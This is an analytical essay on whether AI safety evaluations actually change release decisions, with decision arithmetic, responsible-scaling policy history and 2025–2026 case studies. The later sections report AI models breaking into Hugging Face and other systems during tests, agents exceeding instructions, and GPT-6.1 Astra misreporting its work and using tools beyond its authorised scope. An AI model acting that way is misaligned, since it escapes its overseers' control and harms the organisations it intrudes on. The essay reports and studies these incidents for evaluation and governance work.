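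The cheap test therefore informs a decision about whether to run a harder one. That is a legitimate use, but the last test in the series has to inform some other kind of action. Mougan and colleagues judge a test's effectiveness by how much it reveals about the risk and don't consider what the regulator would do with the result. If the regulator would require the same safeguards whatever the result, the burden of testing would have no benefit.

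Customers can use results too. A hospital choosing between two models can act on their error rates, even if neither developer would have delayed a launch over them. But the hospital would often have to rely on figures that only the developer or a single tester had reported. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time.

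This defence is too easy. Almost any result might inform somebody, so that possibility alone can't justify a test. The defence works when an evaluator can say who would use the result and for what. Chou and colleagues accept this condition, arguing in the same paper that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making.

### Testing as a sign of diligence

The less flattering explanation is that a company runs some tests because careful companies are expected to. Organisations behaved like this long before AI. *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (Feldman and March, 1981) observed that organisations systematically gather more information than they use and then ask for more. It concluded that social norms make the use of information highly symbolic. Collecting a lot of it makes someone look like a competent decision-maker, whether or not it affected the decision.

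Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog summary of their paper, quotes their description of people who "ask for reports and do not read them" and sets out their less obvious explanations. The people who gather information are often not the people who use it, so they have little reason to care whether it is relevant. Decision-makers expect others to judge them in hindsight, so they have reason to collect more than they need. And people who want a particular outcome supply information that supports it, which eventually makes everyone distrust all of the information.

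These explanations fit AI companies well. Safety teams run the tests, but executives decide whether to launch. After an accident, a long list of evaluations would help a company argue that it had been careful, even if no result could have stopped the release. This can happen without cynicism, because the team may sincerely hope that its results matter and the executives may feel reassured by the amount of work.

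But they also note that organisations collect a great deal of information just to monitor themselves, and most of it goes unused because nothing is wrong. A smoke alarm that has never gone off still serves a purpose. So a record of results that changed nothing is weak evidence that the testing was symbolic, unless some of those results were bad.

Leicht worries about cases where evaluation results look bad and the developer launches the model anyway. Each such case makes it more normal to do nothing and gives opponents of regulation a precedent. They can point out that evaluators raised concerns about an earlier model, such as OpenAI's o1, that the company released it anyway, and that no disaster followed.

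Leicht argues that if evaluators' results show that a current model is seriously dangerous, they should be publicly demanding that the company stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, which Leicht thinks was the case, then alarming headlines about the current model are overblown, and people will discount the next warning.

Leicht proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, turn the results into a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". That person should also say whether a finding concerns this model or the path towards later ones. This would let readers check afterwards who had raised a false alarm.

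Leicht makes a political prediction but gives no data on whether ignored results weaken later ones. The argument also leaves out cases between the two descriptions, such as a model that is safe to release only with strong safeguards. The recommendation would still help, because a finding labelled as a warning about future models has a clear use even if today's launch goes ahead, and nobody could fairly count that launch as proof that evaluations don't matter.

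### Evidence that would tell learning from symbolism

A company that says it tests to learn should be able to show what it learned. The best evidence would be a record, made at the time, of which findings led to which changes. Zhang and Esposito write that either such a record or an experiment could have settled their question. The experiment would deliberately vary the amount of evaluation over time and check whether the agent improves faster when there is more of it.

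Chou and colleagues also want companies to record how findings informed later decisions. The record should include inconclusive and abandoned tests, since otherwise it will mostly contain successes. They disagreed about how much detail to require. Some wanted teams to state a hypothesis before every test, while others expected that requirement to produce false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. For safety tests, one line stating the finding and what changed because of it might be enough.

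Even before such a record builds up, a company could check whether evaluations affect its release decisions. Its release committee could write down a decision before opening the evaluation report, then decide again after reading it. If the decision never changes over several releases, even when a report contains bad news, the tests are probably not informing it. Committee members might write a cautious first answer to protect themselves, so the comparison would work best if the first decision stayed private.

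How a company responds once every new model passes a test is also evidence of why it runs the test. A team that wants to learn will replace the test with a harder one, but a team that mainly wants to look thorough has no reason to, because a passed test looks good in a system card.

### A check to run before testing

Evaluators and decision-makers can avoid much of this trouble before anyone pays for a test. The evaluator lists each result the test could produce, and the decision-maker states what they would do after each one. Someone then estimates the chance that the decision-maker would actually do it.

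Someone other than the decision-maker should estimate how likely the company is to act on a bad result. Decision-makers will usually promise to respond, and may be sincere, but past behaviour is a better guide than a promise. If the company acted on one of its last ten bad results, 10% is a reasonable starting point, although ten cases are too few for a precise figure.

For the developer in the worked example, with a prior of 10% and a default of releasing as planned, the completed check might look like this:

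| Result | Chance of the result | Stated action | Saving if the developer takes it | Chance that it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 17% | Add safeguards | 27.6 | 10% |
| Clean | 83% | Release as planned | 0 | Near 100% |

If the developer always acts on a flag, the test is worth the 4.7 calculated earlier. If there is a 10% chance that the developer acts on a flag, the test is worth 0.47. If the test costs 1 to run, it is worth running only when that chance is above 1 ÷ 4.7, or about 21%. This assumes that the developer is equally likely to act on a correct flag and a false alarm, and that it releases as planned whenever it ignores a flag.

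The high chance in the bottom row adds nothing to the test's value. Companies can easily overestimate that value, because a committee that follows the test's advice nine times out of ten may be following it only when the advice is to go ahead.

Zhang and Esposito use similar arithmetic to ask whether Zara's evaluations paid for themselves. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month. By September the firm was getting about 428 fewer complaints about interviews each month than if these had kept pace with other technical complaints. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the evaluations covered the reviewers' pay as long as they caused at least 18% of that reduction. The average reduction over the summer was much smaller, so the evaluations would have had to cause a larger share of it to cover the reviewers' pay. Nobody can measure the true share from the firm's records, but its engineers can probably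 judge whether 18% is plausible.

The check can include other people who might use the result, with the same questions for each. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of acting on the result and would gain 2 from the test if it did. That adds 0.6 to the developer's 0.47, for a total of 1.07, so the test is just worth running for the two together. The developer would still lose by paying for it alone, so the regulator would have to share the cost or require the test.

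If the total is too low, a better test is unlikely to help. A perfect test would be worth 7 to a developer that always heeds it, but only 0.7 at a 10% chance of being heeded, which is less than its cost of 1. If the developer instead raised that chance to 50%, the original test would be worth 2.35.

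## Commercial pressure and fixed release dates

If acting on a flag from a safety test would cost a developer more than the harm it would prevent, ignoring the flag is the developer's best choice and doesn't necessarily reflect carelessness or dishonesty. The test then had no value to the developer from the start. Commercial pressure can create this situation by raising the cost of acting on a flag.

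### The cost of delay

In the worked example, adding safeguards leads to a loss of 30 if the model is dangerous and 10 if it is safe. The safeguards themselves account for 10 in both cases, and the other 20 is the harm that still gets through when the model is dangerous. The 10 is k, the cost of delay, which covers engineers' time, sales lost while the release is delayed, harmless requests that the safeguards block, and customers who leave for a competitor.

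The developer still has a prior of 10%, so the test flags 17% of all models, including the 8% that are dangerous and correctly flagged. Acting on a correct flag prevents 80 units of harm, which averages 0.08 × 80 = 6.4 units per model. The developer loses k on every flag, right or wrong, which averages 0.17k per model. The test is therefore worth 6.4 − 0.17k per model.

This formula holds when k is at least 8. Below that, the developer would add safeguards even without a test, so a test could help only if its result led the developer to leave them out.

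| Cost of delay (k) | Switch point | Choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | Add safeguards | 0 |
| 4 | 5% | Add safeguards | 1.7 |
| 8 | 10% | Either | 5.0 |
| 10 | 12.5% | Release as planned | 4.7 |
| 20 | 25% | Release as planned | 3.0 |
| 30 | 37.5% | Release as planned | 1.3 |
| 40 | 50% | Release as planned | 0 |

The test's value reaches zero when k is about 37.6. Above that, the test is just as accurate and a flag still raises the probability of danger from 10% to 47%, but the developer releases as planned.

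A more accurate test could restore some of the value. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 10%, a flag would raise the probability of danger to 64%, and the test would be worth 1.4 even at a k of 40. So a developer under heavy commercial pressure needs more accurate tests than one under light pressure. But accurate tests usually take longer, and a developer in a hurry doesn't have time to run them.

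### Harm that falls on other people

The analysis so far assumes that the developer counts all of the harm as its own loss. A company that looked only at its finances would count lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but not injuries to people who never dealt with it.

With k back at 10, a flag changes such a company's choice only if the company bears more than about 27% of the harm. After a flag, the safeguards prevent 37.6 units of harm on average (47% of 80), and k is about 27% of that. A company that bears 20% of the harm would ignore the flag, so the test has no value to it, although acting on the result would still reduce everyone's combined losses by 4.7 units. If k were 20, the threshold would be 53%.

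No company can lose more than it is worth, so it tends to pay for a smaller share of the damage as the damage grows. If a model broke into a few customers' networks, the developer might pay for most of the damage, but a pandemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for. Safety frameworks focus mainly on disasters on that scale, where a developer's financial reasons to act on a test are weakest compared with the harm.

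### Announcing a date before testing

A developer can raise its own cost of delay by announcing a release date. Customers plan around the date, partners prepare their products, and missing it is embarrassing. Suppose an announcement raises k from 10 to 40. Of every 1,000 models, the test flags 170, of which 80 are dangerous:

- If the developer ignores the flags, it loses 80 × 100 = 8,000, or 8.0 per model.
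- If it acts on them, it loses 80 × 20 for the remaining harm and 170 × 40 for the delays. That makes 8,400, or 8.4 per model.

The developer therefore ignores the flags. If it had tested before announcing, it would have lost only 3.3 per model by acting on them. Dangerous models that the test misses add another 2.0. With the same model and test, the developer therefore expects to lose 5.3 if it tests first and 10 if it announces first.

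Announcing the release date before the test would make sense only if the early publicity were worth more than 4.7, a loss that the people who choose the date may never consider. The early announcement makes the test useless, because by the time a flag arrives weeks later, executives who ignore it really are choosing the smaller loss.

The simplest remedy is to test before announcing a release date. A developer that needs to announce a date early can leave enough time to build safeguards if an evaluation flags a risk, so that the launch wouldn't have to move. It can also make the date conditional. When Anthropic moved its next training run to January, it said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Such a condition makes a delay less damaging only if customers and investors take it seriously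 when they hear it.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known case of a release date set before testing. In July 2024, The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the events, reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The testers squeezed their work into one week, despite complaints from some employees. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

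According to the same report, staff expected the model to pass. If they had good reason to be nearly certain, the tests had little value for that launch, so rushing them lost little. But OpenAI had only recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, and its staff learned that the tests would have to fit the launch date. Applying that lesson to a later model closer to a threshold could do more damage.

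An announced or planned date does not make a launch inevitable, as OpenAI showed when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Less time to test

Fixed release dates limit the time available for safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published an updated Preparedness Framework shortly after these reports. Under the updated framework, OpenAI combines automated tests with more detailed reviews.

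OpenAI's answer is partly reasonable, because the number of days is a poor measure of a test's quality and a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has yet thought to write questions about. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

If a shorter test in the example catches 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with the same false alarm rate, the test's value falls from 4.7 to 2.6 when k is 10 and from 1.3 to zero when k is 30. It falls to zero because a flag from the shorter test raises the probability of danger to only 36%, which is below the switch point for k = 30. A deadline that both shortens a test and raises the cost of delay can therefore make the test worthless, even if neither change would do so alone.

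### Pressure on the threshold

A developer can also keep its launch date by deciding that the model has not crossed the threshold. Outsiders rarely see this because the pressure affects judgements made inside the company. Karnofsky, who began working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025 and led the latest rewrite of its policy, describes this pressure unusually frankly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

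Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause alone if it declared that a model had crossed the next threshold for weapons or automated research. That could have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

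Karnofsky was arguing for the new policy and the story helps his case, but it is still credible because few people volunteer that their employer's risk assessments were under this kind of strain. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the same incentive and warns that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

Requiring a drastic response can give a developer a reason to break the rule, as the worked example shows. Suppose the only response to a flag is a pause that prevents all of the harm but loses 60. Going ahead after a flag loses 47 on average, so a developer free to choose would go ahead. If the rule had instead required ordinary safeguards at a k of 10, the developer would have followed it willingly. Committing to a response with such a large loss also gives everyone at the company a reason to find the test result unconvincing.

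Anthropic's solution was to separate its description of the risk from the consequences. Karnofsky expects the company's risk reports to be more honest now that a particular conclusion no longer triggers such severe requirements. That is plausible, but even a completely honest report has no value for a launch decision if the company would launch regardless of the findings.

In place of the old policy, Karnofsky relies on softer incentives. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, and if a team misses one, the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed and performance reviews suffer. Karnofsky thinks the old policy also worked mostly through this kind of pressure. He accepts that it is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training, and he calls the overall effect an open question.

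### Exceptions for competitors

Some policies let a developer relax its requirements in response to a rival's actions. When METR introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that a company could continue developing its models even if this was no longer safe, provided that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted every other way to stop them.

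OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

The three approaches ask different things of a company that goes ahead:

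| | When the company may go ahead | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers create unacceptable risks, and all other remedies have failed | Tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development is no longer safe |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective |
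| Anthropic, 2026 | Generally its own decision, though some competitive situations still require a delay | Compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' in a risk report, and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation |

Companies would be unlikely to use METR's version casually, because few chief executives would want to tell a government that their own product was dangerous. OpenAI's conditions are easier to meet. Requiring OpenAI to announce the change is valuable because outsiders would at least know about it, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the risks had changed and whether its adjustment made them worse.

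If several companies adopted the clause, one careless release would also give all of them grounds to loosen their requirements, and each could truthfully say that it was still more protective than the developer responsible. Before testing, a developer would then have to consider what its rivals might release in the meantime, as well as how it would respond to a bad result.

It is uncertain whether the clause will last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said in August it was rewriting the document, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

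### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to hold back models whose risks it could not keep acceptable. In its announcement, Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky says the biggest change in the new version is the move away from implied commitments to pause even if other developers do not. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people easily got the impression that its promises were unconditional, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

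The main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity. In a passage GovAI quotes, Anthropic adds that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind. Amodei applies the argument to countries, saying that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

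Karnofsky also thought a unilateral pause would fail as a warning, because the evidence of danger was still unclear and most people would see it as a false alarm. He thought the pause might also have to last years. The old policy seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers once models had capabilities that Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of achieving within two years. He saw no way to meet that requirement in time without pausing or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar.

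The strength of the argument about rivals depends on what the company is being asked to do. Suppose that when a developer in the worked example acts on a flag, its rivals cause some fraction of the harm that its safeguards would have prevented. With a k of 10, acting is still the better choice unless that fraction is above about 73%. With a k of 30, the limit is about 20%. So even when careless rivals are a good reason not to stop for years, they can be a poor reason to leave out an inexpensive classifier.

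Critics of the change distrust the flexibility it gives Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the abandoned commitments included one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and whether it had benefited from them. Amodei's account suggests that a reputation for caution helps with recruitment. He says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He doesn't mention the pause pledge, but employees who joined because of it would have good reason to feel misled.

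Karnofsky thinks it is fair to worry that companies will bend flexible rules, but he also thinks rigid promises can force a company to do things that turn out to be bad for safety. Both concerns are legitimate, and a developer could partly address them by making firm promises only about smaller steps, such as a few weeks' delay after an evaluation flags a problem, and staying flexible about whether to stop altogether.

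Another criticism is that Anthropic helps create the race it describes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have left the company in recent months, and that some of them argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead gives a company more influence over safety but also speeds up the field. If so, a leading company does not simply have to accept how its rivals behave, because its own pace affects theirs.

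Every company can also make this argument at the same time. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers describe a race that they can't safely slow on their own, and ask governments and rivals to impose restraint. Each company may be right about its own position, and as a result none slows down. Karnofsky doubts that mutual promises would solve this, because he thinks some developers would race whatever the others did.

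The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each slowed down alone in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, while Anthropic was saying that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic announced its delays in November. Amodei described six weeks as substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

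Both cases show that a company can survive a delay of weeks without an agreement from its rivals, and many of the decisions that evaluations inform involve delays of about that length. The cases are consistent with Karnofsky's prediction, which was only that no frontier company would slow down significantly because a policy of this kind required it to. Anthropic's delay was voluntary.

### What raises the cost of releasing

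Some commercial pressures favour caution, because a bad release can also cost the developer money. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Incidents like these increase the share of the harm that a developer expects to bear. In the example, if that share rose from 20% to 40%, the test's value to the developer would rise from zero to about 0.9.

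Postponing a launch would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened while the companies were testing their models. A company that responds to launch pressure by keeping a powerful model for its own staff still takes on much of the risk.

Legal liability should have a similar effect to incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that AI developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models caused damage. His remark is weak evidence of what a court would decide, because he was arguing that fears about AI were a distraction and not a reason to regulate, and Nvidia makes its money selling chips to these developers. The article also reports that Anthropic listed existential risks to humanity in the prospectus for its stock-market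 listing. Disclosing a risk to investors doesn't make the company pay for any harm that results.

Customers can give a developer commercial reasons to strengthen safeguards or to loosen them. A business that suffers a break-in may switch to another developer. But Anthropic's September update to its Fable and Mythos models was partly a response to complaints that the earlier version cost too much and refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers notice a refused request at once, but they may never learn about an attack that a safeguard prevented. Their everyday complaints are therefore more likely to push a developer to loosen safeguards than to strengthen them.

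A company's own staff may be a stronger restraint, because AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt that their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

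OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its delays in training a recent model. The report shows that people close to the decisions doubt that a bad result would stop a launch. It doesn't show how common these doubts are, because the employees were anonymous and the people most worried about safety were probably the most willing to talk. It also doesn't describe a test result that executives overruled.

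### Pressure from the stock market

Those doubts came as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety research against developing models that would win customers before the offerings. Executives at both had argued that the two goals didn't inherently conflict, because more powerful models mostly seemed better at following users' intentions. Even if that is true, safety can still conflict with a release date, because a safer model can take longer to finish.

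Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A CNN report carried by Scripps News put the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. The shares first fell below their offering price on 24 November, in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. A falling share price gives executives reason to fear how the market would react to a delayed release.

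Yet when Anthropic announced its delays on 30 November, the shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. They may have risen because investors thought the delays made an expensive accident less likely.

A one-day move in the share price proves little, though, because investors had more than the delays to react to. Amodei published a long essay that day proposing regulation of the whole industry. Nolan reports that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown. The shares had just fallen a long way, and newly listed shares often swing sharply. Amodei himself called the delays costly.

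Launch decisions depend on how much executives expect a delay to cost, and they can be wrong. If they overestimate how severely investors will punish a delay, they will ignore some safety warnings that would have justified one. Companies could estimate the cost better by comparing changes in share prices, sales and customer numbers in the months after several delays with those at rivals that released on time.

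## Cases in which results changed a release or its safeguards

A bad test result is only one of many reasons developers delay or restrict models. Before crediting a result with a change, an outsider needs to know what the company would have done without that result, and whether anything else at the time could explain the decision. Companies seldom publish their plans, so outsiders usually have to work from a release date, a threshold in a safety framework, or an executive's account given months later.

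Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are weak examples of evaluation results changing safeguards, because Anthropic and OpenAI had largely settled on the stronger safeguards before the results came in. The evidence is better for some other models.

### A warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Dario Amodei on Slack, worried that without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create a biological weapon. The release was days away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Infobae's Spanish-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting adds that rivals were rushing out their own models and that Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion.

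Amodei told his staff to take the time they needed for rigorous tests, which delayed the launch slightly. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei described the decision to wait as painful.

Infobae does not identify the test behind the warning, but it may have been Anthropic's virology evaluation. In an account of its red team's work, Anthropic reported that Claude went from performing worse than world-class experts to comfortably outperforming them within a year on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It also called the model's abilities in biology uneven. Such scores could reasonably alarm a safety team without establishing how much practical help the model would give.

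Under Anthropic's policy, if the model needed ASL-3 protections and the company couldn't put them in place at once, it would have to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the launch.

The extra tests mattered to the decision, even though Anthropic released the model in the end. After the safety team raised the alarm, releasing on schedule was no longer the obvious choice until the tests gave a reassuring result.

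The worked example shows how much such a result can be worth. After a flag, the developer adds safeguards, and repeating the same test can't change that decision. A better test can. Suppose the follow-up catches 90% of dangerous models, wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and makes its errors independently of the first test. Of 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous and 90 are safe:

- If the developer adds safeguards to all of them, it loses 80 × 30 + 90 × 10 = 3,300.
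- If it runs the follow-up first, it adds safeguards to 72 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. It releases 81 safe models as planned, and also the 8 dangerous ones that the follow-up missed. It loses 72 × 30 + 9 × 10 + 8 × 100 = 3,050.

The follow-up saves 250, or about 1.5 per flagged model, all of it from the clean results. Waiting a week for the better test is worthwhile if the delay loses the developer less than the follow-up saves.

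The order of events makes it very likely that the safety team's concern caused the delay and that the later tests ended it. However, the evidence comes from one news organisation's reporting, and the change was small. The effect on the next model may have been larger, because Anthropic cited 3.7 Sonnet's progress in biology as a reason for preparing ASL-3 protections for Opus 4.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

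Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Claude Mythos Preview. The stated reason was the risk of misuse for hacking. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic released the models generally once stronger cyber safeguards were in place. He thought the wait had probably used up a significant part of the company's several-month lead over competitors.

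Restricting access makes sense when an ability helps attackers and defenders equally, because defenders can find and repair flaws first. It works only until someone else builds a similar model. In October, Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The four months of restricted access were still useful, because attackers in October can't exploit a flaw that a partner repaired in April.

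The restriction is well established, but its connection to a test result is much less so. In Constantin's report, Amodei names no test, score or threshold. Someone at Anthropic must have judged that the model was too good at hacking for the safeguards then available, and that judgement probably rested on evaluations. But an outsider can't tell which result would have allowed a general release in March. A company might also limit access to a new model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

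Amodei also gave his explanation late and during an argument. He was replying on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over a leaked AI safety bill. A statement dated February about what the safeguards had to achieve would have been much stronger evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, after running internal evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had "critical" cyber capabilities. In response, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a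 model specifically over cyber concerns. That description would not fit if the four months Mythos spent with selected partners count as slowing.

OpenAI already had a definition of Critical in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives its two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
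- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI started with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because some of the flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and wrote much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

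Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The rating still required judgement, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's public description of the expert tests covers two targets. Two such successes are strong evidence of a general ability, but a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that two targets are not "many".

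OpenAI had by then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It trained the model to refuse more hacking requests. When OpenAI tested it with attempts to trick it into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days.

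OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, including work by people defending their own systems.

Astra is the best-documented case of a result changing a release, because a written rule existed before the test, the result crossed the rule's threshold, and OpenAI broadly followed the rule. The rule also limited how much changed, because the version of the framework in force in 2026 allowed a release once OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The original version, published in December 2023, would have required OpenAI to stop developing a model that still rated Critical after accounting for its safeguards.

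### Separating the rating from the Hugging Face break-in

A real incident complicates the account of Astra's delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it better isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. It kept certain larger runs for future Astra versions on hold longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

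OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the break-in rather than to Astra's test results. Astra had no part in the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

The company responded to the break-in and the Critical rating during the same weeks, so outsiders can't tell how many days of delay each caused. The measures are easier to attribute. Isolated training systems and closer monitoring are natural responses to models acting without permission. Keeping advanced hacking abilities away from ordinary customers makes more sense as a response to the Critical rating, since the break-in involved no malicious customer.

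After the incident, OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. It set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the traps in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never did, although its true rate may not be zero, since even 100 clean runs would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. This was still another reassuring result that mattered, because a score like Sol's would have made a September release much harder to defend.

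### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

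Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used external tools and services without asking permission.

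GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that keeps going when something blocks it finishes more tasks, but it is also more likely to get around a deliberate block. A company that measured only how many tasks a model finished would probably have judged GPT-6.1 Astra the better product and released it. OpenAI had let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

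OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within their authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it in early September. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly, and OpenAI withheld it later that month but still released GPT-6.1 Sol, another model of the same generation. These decisions suggest that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model had behaved, not because of a general halt to releases.

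This isn't a controlled comparison, because the circumstances changed in between. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites, and had paused training of its most advanced models. Engadget lists other incidents, including a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system, and reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the company's leaders were also about to meet President Trump in Washington. Another model that ignored its limits would have been extremely embarrassing for OpenAI at that point.

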